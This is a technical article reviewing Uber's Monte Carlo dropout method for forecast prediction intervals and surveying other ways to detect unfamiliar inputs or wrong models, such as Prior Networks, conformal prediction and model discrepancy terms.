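Uber monitors millions of metrics about its services and needs an alarm when one of them takes an unusual value. A simple rule is to raise an alarm whenever the observed value falls outside a 95% prediction interval. If the intervals are too narrow, ordinary values set off alarms. Zhu and Laptev report that Uber's earlier forecasting network, which gave no measure of uncertainty, caused many false alarms on holidays, when its forecasts were least reliable. Holidays are hard to forecast because there are few past examples to learn from, as *Engineering Extreme Event Forecasting at Uber with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Uber, 2017) illustrates with New Year's Eve.

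Zhu and Laptev wanted prediction intervals that also widen when a series looks unlike the training data. They call the uncertainty from this distribution shift mis-specification. Their method has to estimate it from a trained network within milliseconds, so they based the method on Monte Carlo dropout.

### The encoder and the forecasting network

The model has two parts, trained one after the other. One part, an encoder, compresses the past 28 days of trips into a short list of numbers called the embedding. The encoder is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes a series one step at a time and carries an internal memory forward. Its two layers have 128 and 32 units.

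To train the encoder, Zhu and Laptev attach a decoder, a second LSTM that produces the values following the 28 days from the embedding, with the last few observed values as a guide. They describe this as reconstructing the series, but the decoder is predicting later values, so the embedding must hold whatever in the 28 days helps to predict them. When they plotted the training embeddings in two dimensions, weekdays and weekends formed separate clusters, with Fridays mostly in between, but the cities did not form clusters.

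The decoder is not used after this step. A forecasting network with three layers of 128, 64 and 16 units then learns to predict the next day's trips from the embedding and external features, such as whether the day is a holiday. These features are added after the encoder, so the encoder receives only data from the past 28 days.

### The two algorithms

Algorithm 1 produces the forecast and the part of the spread that comes from dropout. Its inputs are a new 28-day window $x^*$, the encoder $g$, the forecasting network $h$, the probability $p$ of switching a unit off, and the number of passes $B$.

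1. Begin a loop over passes $b = 1,\dots,B$.
2. Run the encoder on $x^*$ with random units switched off, which gives an embedding $e_{(b)}$. The same units stay off for all 28 days of a pass.
3. Join the external features to $e_{(b)}$ to form $z_{(b)}$.
4. Run the forecasting network on $z_{(b)}$, again with random units switched off, to get a forecast $\hat y_{(b)}$.
5. End the loop.
6. Average the forecasts to get $\hat y^*$.
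7. Compute their variance, $\eta_1^2$.
8. Return $\hat y^*$ and $\eta_1$.

Algorithm 2 adds the noise and gives the total:

1. Run Algorithm 1 on $x^*$.
2. Begin a loop over the validation examples.
3. Forecast each one with both networks and no dropout.
4. End the loop.
5. Average the squared errors of these forecasts to get $\eta_2^2$, the held-out estimate of inherent noise.
6. Combine the two parts as $\eta = \sqrt{\eta_1^2 + \eta_2^2}$.
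7. Return $\hat y^*$ and $\eta$.

The 95% interval is $\hat y^* \pm 1.96\,\eta$. For example, if $\eta_1$ is 3 and $\eta_2$ is 4, $\eta$ is 5 and the interval extends 9.8 on either side of the forecast. With $B$ passes, the random error in the estimated spread is proportional to $1/\sqrt B$, and Zhu and Laptev found a few hundred passes sufficient.

### Results on daily trips

Zhu and Laptev used four years of daily counts of completed trips in eight large cities in the United States and Canada. They trained one model for all eight cities on the first three years, validated it on the next four months, and tested it on the last eight months. They took logarithms of the counts and subtracted the first day's value in each window from the rest, which removes the long-term trend. The dropout rate was 5% in every layer.

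The table compares their forecasts with those of a plain LSTM of similar size. The error is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which measures each miss relative to the sizes of the forecast and the outcome. The other columns give the coverage of the 95% intervals for three ways of computing the spread.

| City | Error, plain LSTM | Error, full model | Coverage, dropout in forecasting network only | Coverage, dropout in encoder too | Coverage, noise added as well |
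|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 11.0 | 7.3 | 78.33% | 91.25% | 94.30% |
| Boston | 10.0 | 8.2 | 85.93% | 95.82% | 99.24% |
| Chicago | 9.5 | 6.1 | 71.86% | 80.23% | 90.49% |
| Los Angeles | 8.5 | 4.7 | 76.43% | 92.40% | 94.30% |
| New York City | 8.7 | 6.1 | 76.43% | 85.55% | 95.44% |
| San Francisco | 7.3 | 4.5 | 78.33% | 95.06% | 96.20% |
| Toronto | 10.0 | 5.3 | 80.23% | 90.87% | 94.68% |
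| Washington, D.C. | 8.2 | 5.2 | 78.33% | 93.54% | 96.96% |
| Average | 9.2 | 5.9 | 78.23% | 90.59% | 95.20% |

The average error fell from 9.2 to 5.9, or by 36%. Repeating the previous day's figure gave an error of 13.5, and correcting that figure for holidays with a random forest gave 12.5. But the full model has both the separately trained encoder and the holiday features, while the plain LSTM has neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

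The average coverage of 95.20% is almost exactly right, but coverage differs between cities. All the percentages in the table are consistent with a test set of 263 days per city. If the days were independent, chance alone would typically move a city's coverage by about 1.3 percentage points. Chicago's coverage is 4.5 points too low and Boston's is 4.2 points too high, so the intervals were probably too narrow in Chicago and too wide in Boston.

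Zhu and Laptev also plotted the predicted spread on six US holidays. New Year's Eve had the largest spread in all eight cities, and in their experience it is the hardest day to predict. They did not report coverage for holidays separately, although holidays were the original problem. If the intervals missed on all six holidays and on no other day out of the 263, overall coverage would still be 97.7%.

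### Results on anomaly detection

For the alarm system, the network took 12 hours of a metric's minute-by-minute values as input and produced intervals for the next 30 minutes. The test set had 100 metrics, which Uber describes as randomly selected, and people had marked 17 of them as true anomalies. Uber had trained the network on a separate, much larger dataset.

The system raised an alarm for all 17 true anomalies, a recall of 100%. It also raised four false alarms among the 83 normal metrics, so 17 of its 21 alarms were correct, a precision of 80.95%. These figures are rough because there were so few cases. A system that catches only 80% of anomalies in the long run would still catch 17 out of 17 about once in 44 tries, and the plausible range for precision is about 58% to 95%.

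Across all of Uber's metrics, precision improved by 4% over the previous ad hoc method. The calculation took less than ten milliseconds per metric. Zhu and Laptev did not test the alarms with and without encoder dropout, so these results support the system as a whole but not encoder dropout in particular.

An interval that widens for unfamiliar inputs can also make an alarm system miss a real problem. In one of Uber's examples, an unusual rise in a metric had just ended, and the interval was wide enough to contain the normal values that followed. But if the rise had been the start of an ongoing outage, a wider interval would have made an alarm less likely.

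### What encoder dropout measures

Zhu and Laptev attribute the rise in coverage from 78% to 91% to "capturing potential model misspecification". They reason that the encoder learns which features matter in ordinary series, so random changes inside it shift the embedding in meaningful directions. The forecasting network turns those shifts into a spread of forecasts. A series unlike the training data should have a less stable encoding and a larger spread.

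*Evaluating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties of time series deep learning models* (Fang, Shen and Kifer, 2019) provides some independent support for this. Fang and colleagues trained a separate LSTM to predict soil moisture in each of 18 regions of the United States, then ran it on the rest of the country. The variance from dropout was smallest inside the training region, somewhat larger next to it and much larger further away. The inputs did not include location, so the networks must have picked up differences in soil and climate. But the study treated all of this variance as model uncertainty and did not estimate an encoder's contribution separately.

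Model uncertainty is also the most direct explanation of Uber's result. If dropout approximates the posterior, as Gal and Ghahramani argue, then applying it only to the forecasting network treats the encoder's weights as known exactly. Adding dropout to the encoder accounts for uncertainty about those weights, which should widen the intervals even if the population never changes.

The algorithms have no step that isolates distribution shift. Zhu and Laptev write that the quality of a series's encoding indicates how close the series is to the training set, but neither algorithm measures that quality or the distance to any training example. All the dropout variance goes into $\eta_1^2$. In their article for Uber's blog, *Engineering Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction at Uber* (2017), they accordingly caption Algorithm 1 as approximating both model uncertainty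 and mis-specification.

Dropout variance is not necessarily higher for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, the forecast is their sum, and dropout sets each number to zero with probability 0.05. A number $e$ then contributes $0.05 \times 0.95 \times e^2$ to the variance. If the two numbers are equal in every training window, an embedding of $(2,-2)$ is unlike anything in the training data, but its variance is $0.0475 \times (4+4) = 0.38$, the same as for the familiar $(2,2)$. An embedding of $(0.1,-0.1)$ is also unfamiliar, and its variance is only 0.001. The variance depends on the size of the numbers, not on whether the combination is new. Real networks are not linear, and the soil-moisture result suggests that their dropout variance often grows with distance from the training data, but the method does not guarantee this.

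The test data also make the shift explanation less likely. They come from the same eight cities as the training data, in the months right after the validation period. Most test days were presumably ordinary, so a term that responded only to unfamiliar series would have added little to their intervals and could hardly have raised average coverage by 12 points.

### The missing comparisons

Any added variance raises coverage when intervals are too narrow. *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020) therefore reports the width of intervals as well as their coverage, whereas Zhu and Laptev report only coverage. In a benchmark of forecasts for air quality, traffic and epidemics, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2021) found that methods with better interval scores tended to have both wider intervals and more accurate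 forecasts.

They also left out the combination of noise with dropout in the forecasting network only, but its coverage can be roughly estimated. If the errors are normally distributed, coverage of 78.23% means the stated variance was about 40% of the true error variance. Coverage of 90.59% corresponds to 73%, and 95.20% to 102%. The difference between the last two, about 29% of the error variance, came from the noise term. Adding it to the 40% from the forecasting network gives 69%, which corresponds to coverage of just under 90%.

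By this estimate, adding the noise term alone would have improved the forecasting network's intervals nearly as much as encoder dropout did. Encoder dropout, if added after the noise term, would have contributed between 5 and 6 points instead of 12. The improvement attributed to each term therefore depends on the order in which they are added.

The noise term is surprisingly small in this calculation. It is the average squared error on held-out data, so it should equal the whole error variance if the validation and test months are alike. The noise term alone would then give about 95% coverage. Adding the dropout variance would raise the total to 173% of the error variance and coverage to about 99%, as in Boston.

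The lower average suggests that errors were larger in the test months than in the validation months, or that they were far from normally distributed. Larger errors are plausible, since the test months included New Year's Eve and five other holidays. They would also slightly support Zhu and Laptev's case, because they would suggest there was some shift for the encoder to detect. But coverage averaged over all days cannot show whether the intervals widened on the right days.

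A better experiment would test every combination of the three terms, including noise alone. It would also control for width by multiplying the forecasting network's spread by a constant until its intervals are as wide, on average, as those with encoder dropout. If encoder dropout only adds variance, the two sets of intervals should perform equally well. If it responds to unfamiliar series, the intervals with encoder dropout should be wider where the errors are larger, and should cover more outcomes on unusual days at the same average width.

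One could test for distribution shift directly by leaving a city or all holidays out of the training data and then forecasting them. Running dropout only in the encoder would isolate the encoder's variance, which should rise on the omitted cases by about as much as the squared error does. Holidays would be a hard test because the holiday features bypass the encoder, whose 28-day window may look quite normal the day before a holiday. Training on more data from the same cities would help distinguish shift from model uncertainty, because it should reduce uncertainty about the encoder's weights, while the variance caused by a city still missing from the training data should mostly persist.

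The same setup could test for mis-specification in the statistical sense by replacing the forecasting network with a straight line, which is too simple for the task, and keeping the population the same. In the two-number example, the dropout variance depends only on the weights and the embedding, so it would not show that the line was the wrong model. The held-out errors would increase and be mistaken for inherent noise, as with the line fitted to a parabola.

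### Later versions and tests

Two years later a team at Uber replaced dropout with a different approximation to the posterior. Hu, Szerlip and colleagues (2019), in *Applying SVGD to Bayesian Neural Networks for Cyclical Time-Series Prediction and Inference*, used Stein variational gradient descent, which trains $n$ networks together. If $\theta_i$ holds the parameters of network $i$, each training step of size $\epsilon$ is

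$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}\ln p(D,\theta_j) + \nabla_{\theta_j}k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\Big],$$

where the kernel $k$ is close to 1 for similar networks and close to 0 for very different ones. The part with $\ln p$ moves the networks towards weights with high posterior probability. The gradient of the kernel pushes them apart, so that they do not all end at the same peak. With a single network there is nothing to push against, and the method finds an ordinary MAP estimate.

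Hu and colleagues forecast hourly trips in eight US cities six hours ahead, using data from the previous 144 hours. With 30 networks, the absolute error was 7.41% of total trips, compared with 7.74% for one network of the same design and 8.23% for a simpler network. Using 50 networks instead of 30 did not improve the forecasts further.

Hu and colleagues keep the division into model uncertainty, mis-specification and inherent noise, but assume no mis-specification and compute only the other two. Even so, their predicted spread was larger around holidays than on a normal day in all eight cities. Their noise variances do not depend on the input, so on the model's scale the extra spread must come from differences between the networks' predictions. Wider intervals on holidays are therefore possible without a separate term for unfamiliar data. They did not compare their intervals with those from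 encoder dropout.

The term for the third source, mis-specification, has also changed meaning. In *Probabilistic Deep Learning to Quantify Uncertainty in Air Quality Forecasting*, Murad, Kraemer and colleagues (2021) list it next to model uncertainty and noise, but define it as uncertainty about the model's structure, such as the number of layers. They too set out to estimate only model uncertainty and noise.

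*Predicting regional influenza epidemics with uncertainty estimation using commuting data in Japan* (Murayama, Shimizu and colleagues, 2021) applied the Uber method in full, with dropout in both parts of the model, to forecast weekly influenza cases in Japan's 47 prefectures up to five weeks ahead. The 95% intervals contained between 89.9% and 91.1% of outcomes, whereas the average for Uber's trips was close to 95%.

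The intervals were also far too wide in summer, when there is hardly any influenza, because the method uses one noise figure for the whole year. Murayama and colleagues instead estimated the noise for each week from the five validation weeks around the same time of year:

| Forecast horizon | Average width, Uber method | Average width, seasonal noise | Coverage, Uber method | Coverage, seasonal noise |
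|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 967 cases | 675 cases | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| 3 weeks | 1,798 cases | 1,191 cases | 90.0% | 88.7% |
| 5 weeks | 2,151 cases | 1,530 cases | 89.9% | 88.2% |

The seasonal intervals were 29% to 34% narrower, and coverage fell by at most 1.6 points, so much of the original width was evidently in weeks when it wasn't needed. Neither version reached 95% coverage, and some winters were unlike those in the training data. For Okayama prefecture, every model predicted too low a peak in 2018, when the epidemic was much larger than in earlier years, and too high a peak in 2020. The seasonal method also needs at least a full year of validation data.

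## Other ways to detect a wrong model or unfamiliar inputs

Encoder dropout combines the effect of unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty about the weights in a single variance. Other methods target one problem at a time. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs compare a new input with the training inputs, so they can flag it before the outcome is known. Detecting a wrong model usually requires outcomes, because a model can be wrong even at familiar inputs, as the normal models were on the two-branch problem.

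### Unfamiliar inputs: distance in feature space

A late layer of a trained network turns each input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, its features. An input is suspicious if its features lie far from those of the training data. The nearest-neighbour version of this idea measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training example. The Mahalanobis version fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and computes

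$$d^2(x) = \min_c\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average feature list of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within classes. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training features hardly vary.

In the two-number embedding discussed earlier, dropout gave the familiar point $(2,2)$ and the unfamiliar point $(2,-2)$ the same variance. Suppose the two numbers have mean 0, variance 4 and a correlation of 0.99 in training. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then 1 for $(2,2)$ and 200 for $(2,-2)$.

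Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, compared methods for detecting unfamiliar images with a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. The unfamiliar images were house numbers, objects from other classes and random noise. The average AUROC was 0.897 for nearest neighbours, 0.883 for a deep ensemble and 0.948 for Ray's own detector, a small network that combines the Mahalanobis distance with two other scores. But Ray trained that network on 5,000 of the house-number images and tested it on others from the same collection, which gave it an advantage over the other methods. The comparison between nearest neighbours and the ensemble is fairer, and nearest neighbours scored only 0.014 higher.

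Ray also found that features that are better for classification can be worse for detection. A training penalty that pulls together features from the same class improved accuracy but lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that some errors of feature-based methods are unavoidable because training may produce features that do not separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. For example, if a classifier of road signs ignores colour, a sign in a colour that never occurred in training has the same features as an ordinary one, and no distance computed from those features can distinguish them. The best distance measure also depends on what the unfamiliar data look like, which the user does not know in advance. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance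 methods easily detect images very different from the training set but do worse on unfamiliar images that resemble it. The paper attributes this to extreme features in the training data, which make nearby unfamiliar images look normal by comparison.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) found that methods that model the density of a network's features did particularly badly on realistic, shifted scenes from a driving simulator. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout were better calibrated than most methods that use a single network.

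Distance from the training data also says nothing about conditional shift, in which familiar inputs lead to new outcomes.

### Unfamiliar inputs: Prior Networks

An ambiguous photograph and a photograph of something entirely new can both lead to a forecast of 50% for each of two classes. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, proposed to distinguish them by having the network output a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single list of them. If $\pi$ denotes the list of class probabilities, the predictive distribution becomes

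$$p(y \mid x^*, D) = \iint \underbrace{p(y \mid \pi)}_{\text{data}}\; \underbrace{p(\pi \mid x^*, w)}_{\text{distributional}}\; \underbrace{p(w \mid D)}_{\text{model}}\; d\pi\, dw .$$

The data level is inherent noise. The distributional level is uncertainty about the class probabilities at a given input, and it should be high when the input is unlike the training data. The model level is the usual posterior over the weights.

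For the distributional level, Malinin and Gales use a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to $\prod_c \pi_c^{\alpha_c-1}$. The network outputs one positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class. Their sum $\alpha_0$ determines how concentrated the distribution is, and the forecast for class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$. With two classes, the entropy split gives these values in nats:

| Input | $\alpha$ | Forecast for the first class | Data part (expected entropy) | Distributional part (mutual information) |
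|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 99, 1 | 0.99 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 50, 50 | 0.50 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| Unfamiliar | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.193 |

With several networks instead of one, applying the entropy split to both $w$ and $\pi$ gives all three parts:

$$H\big[p(y \mid x^*, D)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H[\pi]\big]}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{I(y;\pi \mid w)}_{\text{distributional}} + \underbrace{I(y;w)}_{\text{model}} .$$

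Malinin and Gales used a single trained network for simplicity, which makes the model part of the uncertainty zero. Their experiments therefore measured only the data and distributional parts.

Ordinary labels are not enough to train a network to output the right $\alpha_0$, because multiplying every $\alpha_c$ by ten changes neither the forecast $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$ nor the usual classification loss. Malinin and Gales therefore train on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. The loss is the KL divergence from a target Dirichlet, which is concentrated on the correct class for familiar examples and flat, with every $\alpha_c = 1$, for unfamiliar ones.

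A Prior Network trained on CIFAR-10 recognised house numbers as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.906 for Monte Carlo dropout. A second test added heavy noise to handwritten digits and measured how well each method distinguished them from characters of other alphabets. The AUROC for an ordinary network's entropy fell from 0.988 without noise to 0.584 with it, because the network's forecasts were uncertain for both noisy digits and foreign characters. The differential entropy of the Prior Network's Dirichlet, which measures how flat the distribution is, scored 0.998. But mutual information from the same Prior Network scored 0.223, much worse than guessing, so whether the method works can depend on the choice of measure.

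### Unfamiliar examples or regularisation

The main objection to Prior Networks is that the user must supply examples of unfamiliar inputs for training. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that the true distribution of these inputs is unknown, and suggest using artificial points near the edge of the training data or a different real dataset. Neither option guarantees how the network will respond to kinds of input absent from its training. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) describes a variant in which a generative network produces the examples, so the user need not choose a dataset. The generated examples must still resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the network later receives.

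Evidential networks also output a Dirichlet distribution but can train without unfamiliar data. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, write the loss for an example of class $y$ as

$$L = -\ln\frac{\alpha_y}{\alpha_0} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1)\big), \qquad \alpha_c \ge 1,$$

and measure uncertainty by the number of classes divided by $\alpha_0$. The penalty keeps the Dirichlet close to flat unless the labels justify something sharper. Its weight $\lambda$ is a choice made by the user.

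A small calculation shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose there are two classes and every training example at some input belongs to the first one. The loss is lowest when $\alpha_2 = 1$ and

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{\lambda^2}+4}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this gives $\alpha_1 = 1.6$ and an uncertainty of 0.76. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it gives $\alpha_1 = 100$ and an uncertainty of 0.02. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so ten examples and a million give the same uncertainty. By contrast, a Bayesian posterior over the probability of the first class would narrow with each example. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to many of the loss functions in this family.

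The loss has no term for inputs far from the training data, so $\alpha_0$ need not fall there. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which covers evidential networks for numerical outcomes, acknowledges that the method does not guarantee high uncertainty far from the training data, but argues from experiments that uncertainty usually increases there.

A newer comparison is less favourable. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, trained many kinds of uncertainty-aware classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on pictures of textures and of plants and animals from another source. Deep ensembles clearly beat a single ordinary network at recognising the unfamiliar pictures, while two Dirichlet-based methods, an evidential network and a posterior network, were among the worst. The ranking changed when the task was to predict which familiar ImageNet pictures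 the classifier would get wrong. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at this, and the Dirichlet-based methods still did worse than it.

### A wrong model: predicting the error

The variance of a posterior cannot include an error that every plausible setting of the weights shares. Lahlou and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the error itself. Their method, called DEUP, has four steps when held-out data are available:

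1. Train the main model $f$ on the training set.
2. Compute its loss on each held-out example.
3. Train an error predictor $e(x)$ to predict this loss from the input.
4. Subtract an estimate $a(x)$ of the inherent noise:

$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x).$$

If both estimates are accurate, $u(x)$ is the excess risk, which includes bias as well as uncertainty about the weights. For the flat line fitted to a parabola, $u(x)$ would be 0.44 at $x = 1$, and almost all of it would be bias. The line's model uncertainty would be close to zero with enough data.

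The noise estimate must not include the bias. A network's variance output does include it, so subtracting that output would leave about zero everywhere. Lahlou and colleagues suggest measuring the noise from repeated outcomes at the same input. If that is impossible, they set $a(x)$ to zero and treat $u(x)$ as an upper bound, which may be good enough for ranking inputs if the noise is similar everywhere.

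When a system keeps collecting data, the recorded errors also go out of date, because the main model's error on a new example usually falls once it has trained on that example. Lahlou and colleagues handle this by giving the error predictor extra inputs, such as the density of training data near $x$ and the variance of a Bayesian model or ensemble. In their experiments, $x$ alone was not enough. When they had no held-out data to start with, they repeatedly trained on part of the initial dataset and recorded the errors on the rest.

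For image classification, they made this split by class, so that some classes were unfamiliar to the main model. The error predictor then learned from mistakes on unfamiliar images without using any from the test collection. On CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the actual losses, compared with 0.38 for a deep ensemble and 0.29 for Monte Carlo dropout. It and the ensemble both distinguished the house numbers from the photographs with an AUROC of 0.933. The noise estimate was zero in this test, so the result supports the method's ability to predict error but not its ability to separate error from noise.

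An error predictor is reliable only where it has measured errors to train on. The straight line fitted to inputs between 0 and 1 had an error of 2.17 at $x = 2$, but its held-out errors within the training range were all much smaller. A predictor trained on those smaller errors would have to extrapolate to $x = 2$, and could be as wrong there as the line.

### A wrong model: explicit discrepancy terms

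Scientists often want to keep a model they know to be wrong because its parameters have a physical meaning. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, add a separate function for whatever the model leaves out. In the notation used here, with $m(x,w)$ as the output of a simulator with parameters $w$, their formula, as *Computer Model Calibration or Tuning in Practice* sets it out, is

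$$y = m(x,w) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\delta(x)$ is the discrepancy and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The discrepancy usually has a Gaussian process prior. Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior for $w$ and $\delta$. If $\delta$ is clearly different from zero in some region, the simulator is wrong there, and uncertainty about $\delta$ widens the forecast intervals.

The data constrain only the sum of the simulator's output and the discrepancy $\delta(x)$. Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ plus noise, the simulator is $m = wx$, and the inputs lie between 0 and 1. A slope of 1 with $\delta(x) = x^2 - x$ fits as well as a slope of 0 with $\delta(x) = x^2$. Any other slope $w$ fits equally well with $\delta(x) = x^2 - wx$, so even unlimited data cannot determine the slope. The priors determine which combination has the highest posterior probability.

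Forecasts between 0 and 1 lose little accuracy, because every combination has the same sum. This agrees with *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017), which describes examples where the method gives unreasonable parameter values but proves that, under certain conditions, the method's predictions converge to the true response.

The guarantee does not help far from the data. If the Gaussian process has a covariance that fades with distance, $\delta$ returns to its prior mean, usually zero, and the average forecast becomes $wx$. At $x = 10$, the two slopes then give 10 and 0, while the true value is 100. A discrepancy term also makes less sense in an ordinary neural network, because the weights have no physical meaning and a larger network can learn the missing function directly.

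### A wrong model: comparing model families

Members of a deep ensemble usually share a hypothesis space, so they can all make the same error. Comparing models from different families can reveal such an error. For example, the line and the quadratic model fitted to $x^2$ between 0 and 1 give almost the same predictions there, but at $x = 2$ they predict 1.83 and 4. The variance of these two predictions is 1.2, while the line's own model uncertainty was 0.00044.

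Held-out loss can show which family forecasts better on the training population. The Bayesian alternative gives each family $M$ a probability

$$p(M \mid D) \propto p(D \mid M)\,p(M),$$

where $p(D \mid M)$ is the average likelihood over the family's prior. These probabilities add up to one even if every family is wrong, so with enough data a poor family can reach a probability near 1 because its rivals are worse. It is the same concentration that makes a mis-specified posterior too confident, moved up from weights to families.

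Disagreement between families is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. If the true relation had stayed flat at 1 beyond the training range, both the line and the quadratic would have been wrong at $x = 2$. Choosing families that fail for different reasons requires some idea of what might be wrong.

### A wrong model: predictive checks

A predictive check compares real data with data that the fitted model generates. The user picks a summary statistic, simulates many datasets from the model, and checks whether the statistic for the real data falls within the range of the simulated values. Held-out data are best because the model was not fitted to them.

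The single normal distribution fitted to two clusters shows why the choice of summary statistic matters. For a hundred new outcomes, the model predicts a sample variance of about 1, give or take 0.14. The real sample variance is about 5, so the model clearly fails a check of the variance. But it would pass a check of the average more often than not, because its centre is close to the true mean.

A more general check compares the whole distributions. The maximum mean discrepancy does this with a kernel $k$, which measures how similar two outcomes are:

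$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)],$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are independent outcomes from the model and $b$ and $b'$ are independent real outcomes. With the RBF kernel used earlier, the value is 0.29 for the normal distribution with variance 1. It falls to 0.04 for a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance, and reaches zero only for the true two-cluster distribution. A sample from the true distribution would also give a small positive value by chance, so the user still has to compare the result with simulated datasets.

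*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to check whether a scientific simulator's output matches the observed data, and to reduce errors in the estimates when they don't match. A neural network estimates the simulator's parameters from a short summary of the observed data. If the observations do not match the simulations, the method replaces the summary with the one whose simulated data come closest to the observations, and leaves the network unchanged. The method is meant mainly for datasets in which some points are outliers.

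A predictive check can pass even if the model is wrong. The line fitted between 0 and 1 had the correct overall coverage, and only a summary of how the errors vary with the input would have shown the curve. Held-out data from the old population also cannot show a later shift.

### A wrong simulator: disagreement within an ensemble

Ensemble disagreement can still expose a wrong model if the model is a simulator and the networks were trained on its output. A scientist draws a parameter $\theta$ from its prior, simulates data, and repeats this thousands of times. A network trained on these pairs of parameters and data then maps real observations to a posterior for $\theta$. If the simulator is mis-specified, real observations may look unlike any simulated ones, which makes them unfamiliar inputs for the network.

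In *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025) tested whether several networks would produce different posteriors for such observations. Each dataset had ten measurements, all with mean $\theta$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.01. They trained five networks on 10,000 values of $\theta$ and computed the KL divergence between each pair of posteriors. On data that matched the simulator, the largest divergence was about 0.07. Two normal distributions of equal width have this divergence when their centres are 0.37 standard deviations apart.

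Alvey and colleagues then added a bump of height $a$ to the measurements, which the simulator could not produce. Disagreement within the ensemble rose clearly above the baseline once $a$ exceeded about 0.013, or 1.3 times the noise in one measurement. They generally put the threshold at 1 to 2 standard deviations and call the test highly sensitive. But a standard chi-squared test, which divides each measurement's difference from the best flat line by the noise and sums the squares, would detect a bump of about the same height. Alvey and colleagues recommend running such a test first because it needs less computation. The ensemble is more useful when nobody can write down a simple test for the data.

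The baseline matters because imperfect training also causes disagreement. One of the five networks agreed less well with the other four, which raised the baseline and would have hidden a smaller effect. Alvey and colleagues also warn that all the networks could give the same wrong answer. For instance, if a faulty instrument added 0.03 to all ten measurements, the data would look exactly like ordinary data with a larger $\theta$. The estimate would be off by about 9.5 posterior standard deviations, and neither the ensemble nor the chi-squared test could detect the error.

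### A wrong model: conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not try to find the fault in a model. It sets the width of the prediction intervals from the model's errors on held-out data, so that their overall coverage is right even if the model is wrong. In the simplest version for numerical outcomes, the user computes the absolute error on each of $n$ held-out examples and sorts the errors. For a target coverage $t$, the intervals are

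$$\hat f(x) \pm q, \qquad q = \text{the } \lceil t(n+1)\rceil\text{-th smallest error}.$$

With 999 held-out examples and a target of 95%, $q$ is the 950th smallest error. If the new example comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The argument holds for any model, any kind of noise and any dataset size, as long as the held-out and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

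The guarantee applies to average coverage over all inputs, not to coverage at each input. For the flat line fitted to a parabola between −1 and 1, the 95% conformal interval extends about 0.58 above and below the line. It contains 95% of outcomes overall but only about 21% of those at $x = 1$. Hofman and colleagues compared average coverage with coverage at each input on classification data for which they knew or could estimate the true class probabilities. With a target of 90%, four conformal methods had average coverage of 89% to 90% on artificial data, but only 61% to 64% of inputs had coverage of at least 90%. On MiceBone, a dataset with several annotators per image, 74% to 79% of inputs did.

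The standard guarantee fails under distribution shift because the new error is no longer equally likely to have any rank. If all the held-out inputs lie between 0 and 1, the conformal interval extends about 0.24 on either side of the line fitted there. At $x = 2$ the line is off by 2.17, so the interval contains almost no outcomes. Under covariate shift, weighting the held-out errors by the density ratio $r(x)$ can restore the guarantee if the ratio is known and the two input ranges overlap. Such weighting does not help under conditional shift.

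The main requirements and failures of these methods are:

| Method | Source it targets | Data it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-space distance | Unfamiliar inputs | Training inputs and a trained network | The features ignore what is new, or the new inputs resemble the old ones |
| Prior Network | Unfamiliar inputs, separately from noise | Labelled training data and examples of unfamiliar inputs | The new inputs differ from the unfamiliar examples used in training |
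| Evidential network | Unfamiliar inputs, separately from noise | Labelled training data | The penalty weight determines the uncertainty, which need not rise far from the data |
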